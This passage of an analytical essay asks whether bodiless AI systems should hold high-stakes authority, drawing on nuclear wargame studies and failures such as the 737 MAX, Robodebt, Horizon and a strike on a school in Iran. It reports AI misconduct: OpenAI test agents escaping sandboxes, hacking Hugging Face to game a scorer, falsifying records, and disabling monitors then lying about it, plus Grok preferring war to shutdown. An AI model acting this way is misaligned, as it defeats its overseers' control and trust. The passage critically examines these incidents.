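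In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced a move it did not have to make. Both sides then chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

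| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 percent of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Claude and Gemini typically discussed nuclear strikes as tools, without any sign of horror, while GPT-5.2 tried to limit them to military targets.

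Many readers mistook the 95 percent for a share of decisions, and the title of Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* encourages that reading. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or anything more severe in at most 11 percent of its actions. A rare choice can still occur in many games if the games are long. A player with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in about a third of 20-turn games.

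Payne's scale also ranks two threats above a limited nuclear strike. His count of "tactical use" covers everything from the limited strike up, so it may include some games in which the players only threatened each other.

Accidents also pushed the figures up. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps more severe. It never substituted a milder one. The LessWrong critique counts 46 such accidents. Payne acknowledges that they produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, which leaves Gemini's as the only deliberate all-out attack in the tournament.

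### Missing fear, or a game that rewards escalation

The models still used or threatened to use nuclear weapons very readily, and Payne suggests two possible reasons. They may lack the fear that he believes was behind Kennedy's and Khrushchev's decisions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Or the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks. People have lived with these weapons for only 80 years, and no crisis between great powers has yet led to their use, so nobody knows how much pressure the taboo can withstand. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher quoted by Common Dreams, thinks the problem may go beyond a lack of emotion, because models may not understand stakes as people do.

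The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to how much further it went, and a large enough lead won the game. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, whether or not it felt fear.

The briefings pushed the same way. In one scenario, the model read that failing to strike first meant certain destruction and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, it read that its regime faced destruction and that it had to consider all options. Claude sometimes treated such lines as orders. It justified one strategic nuclear threat by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'".

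Payne replies that models with identical briefings behaved very differently, so the briefings can't explain everything. That is a fair point, but it also counts against the fear explanation, because presumably none of the three models felt any fear. The clearest case is GPT-5.2, which reached the tactical level 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. It had no more fear without a deadline than with one. A defender of the fear explanation could say that a frightened leader would have held back even with a deadline, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

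Even human players would provide only a partial test, since people in a wargame know they are in no real danger. In the closest comparison so far, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national-security experts and language models the same simulated US–China crisis, without nuclear options. They found that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Those models, too, are from an earlier generation.

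League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the players' goals directly. Their game also had two nuclear powers in a border dispute. In the first version, each side set its own agenda, and the models found ways to avoid war. They did so again in the second, after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't say which difference accounts for the milder results. Within their own game, though, the models were equally fearless in all three versions and used nuclear weapons only in the third.

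The texts that models learn from may also matter. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, note that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use the weapons. Records of the private meetings in which officials doubt those threats rarely reach a training set. Touchent's experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fits this explanation. It tested whether cultural associations in a language can strengthen restraint, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

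Models choose to use nuclear weapons much less often when they have no game to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, one-off decisions in 76 escalation scenarios and asked each question five times. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models threatened nuclear use far more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. The average rate of nuclear threats and use combined was 31 percent when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

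That study has no human baseline either, and its results are only partly reassuring. All five answers agreed on just 43 percent of the escalation questions, and in 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, so for now a model is more likely to advise on a strike than to order one, but advice that switches between nuclear and conventional options when the facts haven't changed isn't much use.

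Other simulations have also ended short of catastrophe. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) adds a reason to distrust any open-ended game. If a language model also acts as referee, what it writes determines what happens in the game, so it can escalate a crisis by itself.

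Overall, the experiments suggest that a model's aggression depends more on its goals, its rules and the wording of its instructions than on a lack of fear. This is little reassurance to anyone considering giving such a system authority, because if one sentence in a briefing can make a cautious model aggressive, its caution is only as dependable as the person who writes the briefing.

A recent informal test also suggests that having something to lose can make matters worse. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) reports that Grok would rather take its country into war than let anyone switch it off. In the same test, whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 would kill 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 of its own depended on who the enemy was. It struck in none of 32 cases when the civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this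 pattern. Such a bias would be dangerous in any official, and fear of loss would not obviously correct it.

### Whether a machine can act for moral reasons

The claim that AI systems aren't entitled to high-stakes authority doesn't depend on how well they behave. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in "Moral Zombies" (2021) that algorithms can't be moral agents. She compares them to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. She thinks a zombie couldn't be moral, however well it behaved, because an agent must know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to hurt someone. In her view, an algorithm's "values" are only items on a list with numbers for their importance. Because an algorithm feels nothing, it doesn't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons and nobody can properly hold it responsible.

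A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, so researchers can partly test whether understanding depends on experience. The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 of them in 2006. The patients rated the pain in written descriptions of injuries lower than other people did, but judged pain from faces about as well. Experience evidently adds something to the understanding of pain, though people can learn a good deal without it. Véliz could reply that these patients had known fear, grief and disappointment, and that her argument concerns beings that have never felt anything.

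Even if Véliz is right, it doesn't follow that only moral agents may hold authority. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and shocks it when it detects a dangerous rhythm. The device acts alone and an error can kill, yet hardly anyone thinks it ought to know what dying is like. People accept it because doctors and engineers settled the moral questions beforehand and left it only a narrow technical question. Véliz's argument is stronger where the decision-maker has to weigh values case by case, as a judge does in sentencing.

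Crockett doubts that anyone could settle those questions in advance for life in general. In the Buddhist tradition Crockett writes from, teachers answer questions about goodness with more questions, and students give up the hope of a perfect right answer. People learn this "ethical know-how" from one another, in person. One of Crockett's examples is an afternoon spent lying in the grass with a teacher who was days away from heart surgery, which nobody can do with a chatbot. On this view, a company that tries to program the right moral code into a machine has misunderstood what ethics is.

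This is a plausible account of how people become wise, and it fits the two patients who lost part of the prefrontal cortex in infancy and never developed moral judgment. It is less convincing as a test for authority, because institutions seldom apply it to people. Judges qualify by studying and practising law, and many hold office for decades without anyone checking whether they are wise. A benefits officer may not need much wisdom to apply a clear rule correctly, but needs a lot to decide when the rule is unjust.

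### Bearing the weight of a decision

Some objections would stand even if the machine were always right. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, considers judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the people they decide about. She argues that a person sent to prison for life deserves to have that decided by somebody who appreciates what it means for a human life. She calls this appreciation "bearing the moral weight" and thinks it depends partly on a vulnerability that both people share. In her view, handing the decision to a machine degrades both the defendant, who doesn't get this recognition, and the judge, who gives up a responsibility.

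Better sensors or training wouldn't answer this objection, because it isn't about errors. But honouring it could lead to more errors. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 20 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine would wrongly imprison 10. Insisting on human judges then means that ten more innocent people go to prison so that all 1,000 can have a decision from someone who understands what prison is. Some defendants would surely prefer the machine. Susienka's conclusion allows for that preference better than her argument does, since she defends a *right* to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and people can often waive their rights. She leaves the choice of those cases to public debate, and her main argument doesn't cover weapons or self-driving cars.

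Many decisions that people make now would fail the same standard. A judge who gets through a long list of cases in an afternoon, or an insurance doctor who signs refusals in bulk, has a body and is as mortal as the people affected, but feels little of the weight of each decision.

Another answer is that people can rely on a machine without trusting it. The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out in 1986 that trust can end in betrayal, while someone who merely relies on a thing can only be disappointed. Passengers rely on an aircraft's engines in this way, and the engines' good record is reason enough to do so.

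It takes a very long time to build a record good enough to show that disasters are rare. If each decision has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, and the decisions are independent, the chance of no disasters in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be reasonably confident that a system causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 decisions, its owner would need to see about 30,000 similar decisions without one. A bank could collect that many loan decisions, but no machine or president will ever have a record of 30,000 nuclear crises.

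A personal stake is most valuable when there is no track record to judge by. A passenger who knows nothing about a pilot's history can take some comfort from knowing that the pilot is on the plane too. But a personal stake doesn't guarantee safety. In 2015, a co-pilot deliberately flew a Germanwings airliner into the Alps, killing himself and 149 others.

### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

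The most quoted argument about accountability is that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". The argument comes from a sentence in a 1979 IBM training manual. Bonderud (2025) reproduces that sentence in *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website.

The conclusion that a decision-maker must have something to lose follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations often separate the two roles. A government minister may resign over something a junior official did, and a hospital pays for a surgeon's mistake. Accountability includes explaining a decision, paying for the damage and being punished. A company can do the first two without a body. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly complained that corporations do as they like because they have no bodies to punish and no souls to condemn. Courts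 have since found that fines do influence companies, mainly because their owners and managers have something to lose.

The law could therefore make whoever deploys an AI system liable for what it does. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that responsibility belongs with the deployer. When an AI agent deletes a company's live database, somebody gave it permission to do so, and somebody else decided to deploy it there. Calling the agent "autonomous" hides those choices. But deployers have little to lose if liability isn't enforced, and Medsker and Virmani also find that the law is moving away from holding them liable. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability, and a further proposal would delay meaningful enforcement of its AI Act to 2027 and 2028.

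Spreading responsibility too widely can also leave no one accountable. Bonderud discusses a crash in April 2024 in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist. Police arrested the driver, who admitted to looking at his phone when he was supposed to be supervising the car. One could also blame Tesla, the engineers who wrote the software or the regulator that allowed it on the road. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, says that shared accountability often turns into none. The case also shows that a personal stake may achieve little, since the driver risked injury, prison and lifelong guilt but still wasn't watching the road.

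Officials often have much less at stake than that driver. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl was told that surgeons were removing her appendix. She learned the truth only after she had married and tried to have children. She sued, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the judge was immune from damages. The court protected judges because one who could be ruined by an angry litigant might decide cases out of fear. That is a serious argument against the idea that people with authority should have something to lose.

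A personal stake can also discourage the correction of mistakes. In Britain's Post Office scandal, people with reputations to protect kept defending the faulty Horizon accounting software while courts convicted innocent branch managers. The simulated pharmacy agent that faced deactivation for reporting its own faults had a similar incentive. A stake in finding errors helps, but the threat of punishment often gives decision-makers a reason to hide them.

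Engineers might one day build a machine that could suffer for its mistakes. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger opposes any research aimed at artificial consciousness before 2050 because such machines might suffer. *Artificial consciousness* discusses his proposal alongside ideas for conscious machines that wouldn't suffer. Punishing a machine that could suffer might satisfy some people's sense of justice, but a wrongly convicted prisoner would still need somebody with the power to reopen the case.

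## Where automated decision systems have broken down

When an automated system does serious harm, investigators can often establish who knew about the fault beforehand and what they did about it. Their findings bear on No Substitute, the premise that nothing else in or around an AI system serves the function of bodily feedback. A decision-maker with gut feelings might have prevented the disaster if nobody sensed that anything was wrong, but a body probably wouldn't have helped if many people knew and the decision went ahead anyway.

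Five cases have left enough evidence to check this. They involve an airliner, an Australian welfare scheme, the accounts of the British Post Office, a missile strike in Iran, and AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The first three involved ordinary software that followed fixed rules, but it had no body either. For each case, the questions are what signal of the error existed, who or what received it, why it didn't change the decision, and whether giving the decision-maker a body would have helped.

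### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two vanes measure this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS acted on data from only one, as Flightradar24 explains.

Lion Air received one of these aircraft in August 2018. According to a Senate Commerce Committee timeline of the crash reports, the aircraft began logging messages on 9 October that its angle of attack was out of range. Mechanics eventually swapped the sensor for a second-hand one, which Indonesian investigators later found a repair shop had miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the crew, joined in the cockpit by an off-duty pilot, cut power to the motor it was driving. They landed safely but didn't explain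 how in their note to the mechanics. The next morning, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The system failed like the thermostat whose sensor reads too high, except that the aircraft already carried a second sensor. Boeing had designed an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors gave different readings, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, and the company planned to correct it in 2020.

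In March 2019 the same software, MCAS, brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing all 157 people on board. Nobody disputes that MCAS acted on false data from one vane, but investigators still disagree about part of what happened. Ethiopia's final report blamed Boeing alone, and French and American investigators criticized it for that, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The American investigators, the NTSB, think a bird probably broke off the vane, and they point out that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. Some people involved in the inquiry think the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

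In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In December 2018, after the first crash, analysts at the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't change the software. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and relied in the meantime on a bulletin that told pilots how to respond.

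Another warning came in June 2018, when Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, wrote to the head of the programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He was worried about exhausted workers and rushed production, not about MCAS, and investigators haven't blamed those problems for the crashes. But Pierson had the kind of gut feeling that the argument about bodies values, and Boeing didn't halt production when he asked it to.

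The pilots on both flights also had bodies, and their own lives were at risk. They noticed almost at once that something was wrong, but their alarm had no effect on the software, which kept acting on the faulty reading.

Boeing's redesigned software compares the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack vanes and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can push the nose down only once each time the angle gets too high, and never so far that the pilots can't pull it back up. The US regulator let the MAX return to service in November 2020. Comparing two vanes can show that one is wrong but not which one, so European regulators also asked Boeing to add a third estimate, calculated from other instruments. Boeing fixed the fault by adding an independent measurement and limiting what the software could do, which did not require giving it anything like a body.

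### Robodebt

Australians who receive unemployment benefits report their earnings each fortnight, because the benefit depends on them. The scheme that became known as Robodebt took a person's yearly earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income. Robodebt would average her earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so it would look as if she had hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with years-old payslips, she would get a debt, so Robodebt held authority in the strict sense.

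The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

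Averaging income is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people on benefits often don't. Catherine Holmes, who led the Commission, called the method "patently unreliable" in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that raising debts this way would be unlawful. According to the Commission's report, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for nearly three more years.

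Numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal against them, so no higher court had to rule on the method. When someone won, the department dropped that person's debt and kept using the same calculation on everybody else.

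Robodebt also had the wrong target. The government had already budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings, and false debts counted toward that total as much as real ones. Officials who stopped the scheme would have had to explain the budget shortfall. Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and often asked employers what people had earned. By late 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

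Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, told her superiors in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts, and they dismissed her concerns. She was close enough to the people affected to be upset by it, but she had no authority to change the calculation. The senior officials who had that authority met very few of those people.

### Horizon

The Post Office installed the Horizon accounting system in its branches from 1999. When a branch had less cash than Horizon had recorded, the Post Office routinely assumed that money was missing, not that the record was wrong. It demanded repayment from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or fraud.

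A bug in Horizon that came to light in the Scottish village of Dalmellington in 2015 could make its records wrong. A subpostmistress was entering £8,000 of cash when the screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, which left her branch apparently short by £24,000.

About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted in the Post Office Horizon scandal, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It links at least 13 suicides to the scandal, and at least 59 more people contemplated suicide, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

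Subpostmasters complained about Horizon from the beginning. Many later testified that when they rang the helpline, staff told them nobody else was having the trouble. Each caller knew about one branch, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built the system, could see how many branches had the same problem. English courts made this worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, because the accused couldn't see the records they needed to provide that evidence.

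Senior people at the Post Office had better information. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting after that, but it defended the old convictions for years. Williams found that a number of senior people knew about bugs in the original system and "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) is still examining what executives knew and when. As of July 2026, its website still led with the first volume, which covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation.

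Human courts decided the Horizon cases. In 2010 Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, told a jury that the software was at fault. The jury didn't believe her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The judge and jurors all had bodies, and they could see and hear her. Some of them may have felt uneasy, but a juror couldn't tell from sympathy for Misra whether Horizon had added up correctly.

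### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. A July 2026 US Senate letter put the reported toll at about 120 children and at least 175 people in all. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

Most accounts agree that the data was old. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that the building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and that officers set the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The problem resembles that of the thermostat with a delayed sensor, but with a delay of several years.

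The Pentagon's target-development software alerted users that the intelligence needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. CNN's anonymous sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, so outsiders can't fully check this account.

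Feedback after the strike was also slow. According to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, two rounds of damage assessment had indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third round, a full review of the intelligence. Only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned, although commanders were still choosing targets in the same war. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third round, but other sources thought the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage to itself. If they are right, officials had a personal stake in not finding out more. A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and its director later lost his job.

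The staffing cuts are well established. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and officials said those nine were not allowed to investigate incidents as big as Minab (The Intercept, 2026). The wider programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said that keeping the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Their claim is hard to weigh, because people who worked on a programme tend to think well of it, and commanders who bypassed one set of warnings might have bypassed another.

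The role of AI in the deadly strike on a school in Iran is disputed. The US military plans strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest and rank targets. It also uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign said human analysts had made the mistake. The base was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades, so no AI would have had to pick it. Albergotti thinks AI might even have caught the error, since satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school.

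Six months later, officials involved in the unreleased review gave a different emphasis, telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old imagery and staff cuts (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Both accounts could be true, because people could have put the school on the list while reliance on AI removed the hours when somebody might have noticed it. Neither account establishes what the software did with this target. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know whether or how the military used the company's AI to select targets in Iran.

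O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is about one every 86 seconds. If it took an hour to check that a target was still what the database said it was, nine people working 12-hour shifts would need more than nine days to check 1,000 targets. Those nine weren't the only people reviewing targets, so this is only a rough guide to the workload. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with winning the war.

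The commanders who approved the strikes at Minab had bodies, so it is not obvious that requiring decision-makers to have bodies would have helped. The commanders also had a written warning, which was more specific than a hunch would have been.

### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

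The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed without the attack. They expected the scorer to also check how they had got it, but OpenAI's version didn't.

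There were several warning signs before the break-in. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't understand the significance of this. They wiped the board without realising what it was and let the tests resume. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning and look for misconduct, weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had already improved the monitors with the incident in mind when it made that estimate.

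Some of the agents recognised the problem themselves but continued anyway, much like the commanders who bypassed the alerts. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but went on with it to get the solution. Another stopped over the same concern, then continued when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and software that it puts around ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is some of the most direct evidence against No Substitute, because the model had no body in either version and the difference came from the added instructions and software. But OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and a company that runs a hundred times as many agents could still see about as many break-ins.

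The METR investigation also had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, covered about one week of activity and had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they assessed, though only on a small scale. Agents can therefore alter the evidence that their overseers rely on.

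In October 2026 OpenAI described two smaller incidents in which its AI agents disabled monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing some software. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages during a search of the company's chat system, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other agent was moving a program and removed a monitor to match the example it was copying, then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed it.

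OpenAI suggests that the agents may have been "benign" but too persistent, and admits that it has no satisfying explanation. It had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). It didn't count the two October incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). That seems fair if severity means damage done, but immediate damage is a poor measure of the risk because an agent that removes a monitor also makes its later mistakes harder to notice.

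Of the five cases, the July attack offers the best argument for something like a body. People give up on impossible tasks partly because they get tired and bored, and these agents rarely gave up. An internal measure of wasted effort that built up over hours and made stopping more attractive might have ended many of the runs before the attack. It would have to work differently from the desperation pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which encouraged cheating. OpenAI is trying a more ordinary remedy by rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping.

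### Four kinds of cause

The causes fall into four groups, and most of the cases involve several of them.

| Case | Bad sensing | Wrong target | Ignored complaints | Speed or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | One faulty vane | | Engineer's question, regulator's estimate | MCAS repeated its error within seconds |
| Robodebt | Yearly income spread evenly | Savings that included false debts | Lawyers, tribunals, staff, recipients | About 20,000 letters a week |
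| Horizon | False shortfalls | Protecting the system's reputation | Subpostmasters, a barrister | Same software in thousands of branches |
| Minab | Intelligence years out of date | Number of targets hit | Alerts in the database | Over 1,000 targets in a day |
| OpenAI, July | Monitors not running | Passing the test | Signs that staff saw in May | About 1,200 agents |
| OpenAI, October | Monitoring switched off | Finishing the coding job | | |

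Some of these entries are judgments. For example, Feldstein criticized the number of targets in the war in general, and investigators haven't established that this number explains what happened at Minab.

Bodily feedback would have done little to correct the faulty data. Nobody can feel that a vane is off by 21 degrees or that a database is ten years old, and people found such errors by comparing one source with another. Bodily feedback wouldn't have corrected the targets either. The officials behind Robodebt wanted the savings, and feeling more strongly about their work might just as easily have made them pursue the savings harder.

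Bodies may have helped most by limiting how fast people could make decisions, largely by accident. An officer who has to telephone an employer about each debt can make only so many mistakes in a week, because she gets tired and goes home. When Australia automated this work, it lost that limit as well as the officers' judgment. But an organisation can set such a limit deliberately, as Boeing did when it restricted MCAS to one activation per triggering event.

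### People who got the warning

In every case except perhaps the October incidents, people with bodies received a warning and carried on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, may explain some of this. It doesn't explain the conduct of the officials who had legal advice that Robodebt was unlawful, or of the Post Office executives who knew about the bugs.

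Distance from the harm may explain some of these failures, but not all of them. Someone who thinks bodies are essential could argue that these people were too far away to feel the harm, since a minister reads a figure for debts recovered and a commander sees a point on a map. That fits Colleen Taylor, who dealt with the cases and objected. But the people who tried Seema Misra were in the same room as her, and the 737 MAX pilots were on board the planes. If distance is the problem, the remedy is to bring the complaint to someone who can stop the decision, which would help whether a person or a machine had made it.

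These cases were chosen because they were bad failures, so they can't show how often automated systems fail. An approximate rate exists for the 737 MAX because airlines count their flights. It had two fatal crashes in about half a million flights before regulators grounded it. Nobody has published comparable figures for how many old target entries commanders approved without hitting a school, or how many AI agents stopped when given impossible tasks.

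The warnings are a selected sample too. After a disaster, investigators search for earlier warnings and usually find some, but they don't count the similar warnings that turned out to be false. An engineer's question about a single sensor on the MAX seems obviously important now, but Boeing's engineers must have asked thousands of questions about the plane. This selection makes the people who missed a weak warning look more careless than they were. It is much less of an excuse in the Robodebt and Horizon cases, where explicit warnings continued for years.

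The selection also hides successes. If an officer has a bad feeling about a target and asks for a newer photograph, no inquiry follows and hardly anyone hears about it. The Lion Air crew that switched off the motor and landed safely would probably be unknown if the same aircraft hadn't crashed the next morning.

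## Where systems without bodies do better than people

Driving is a fairer basis than a handful of disasters for comparing automated systems with the people they replace, because people and machines both drive a great deal on the same streets and their crashes are recorded.

A driverless taxi holds authority in the strict sense, because it decides when to brake or turn without anyone's approval and its errors can kill. It has plenty of external embodiment, since its sensors track the traffic and it constantly adjusts its speed and steering in response. It presumably also monitors its equipment for faults, as most new cars do, but it has no hunger, pain or fear. If careful driving depended on these feelings, driverless taxis should crash more than people do.

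### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for a proper comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest such comparison in a peer-reviewed journal and covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The researchers, most of whom work for Waymo, took data on its crashes from reports that federal rules require, and data on human crashes from police records for the same places and kinds of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The biggest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96 percent less frequent per mile.

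Waymo has since extended the count to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even crashes that hurt someone. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

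| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
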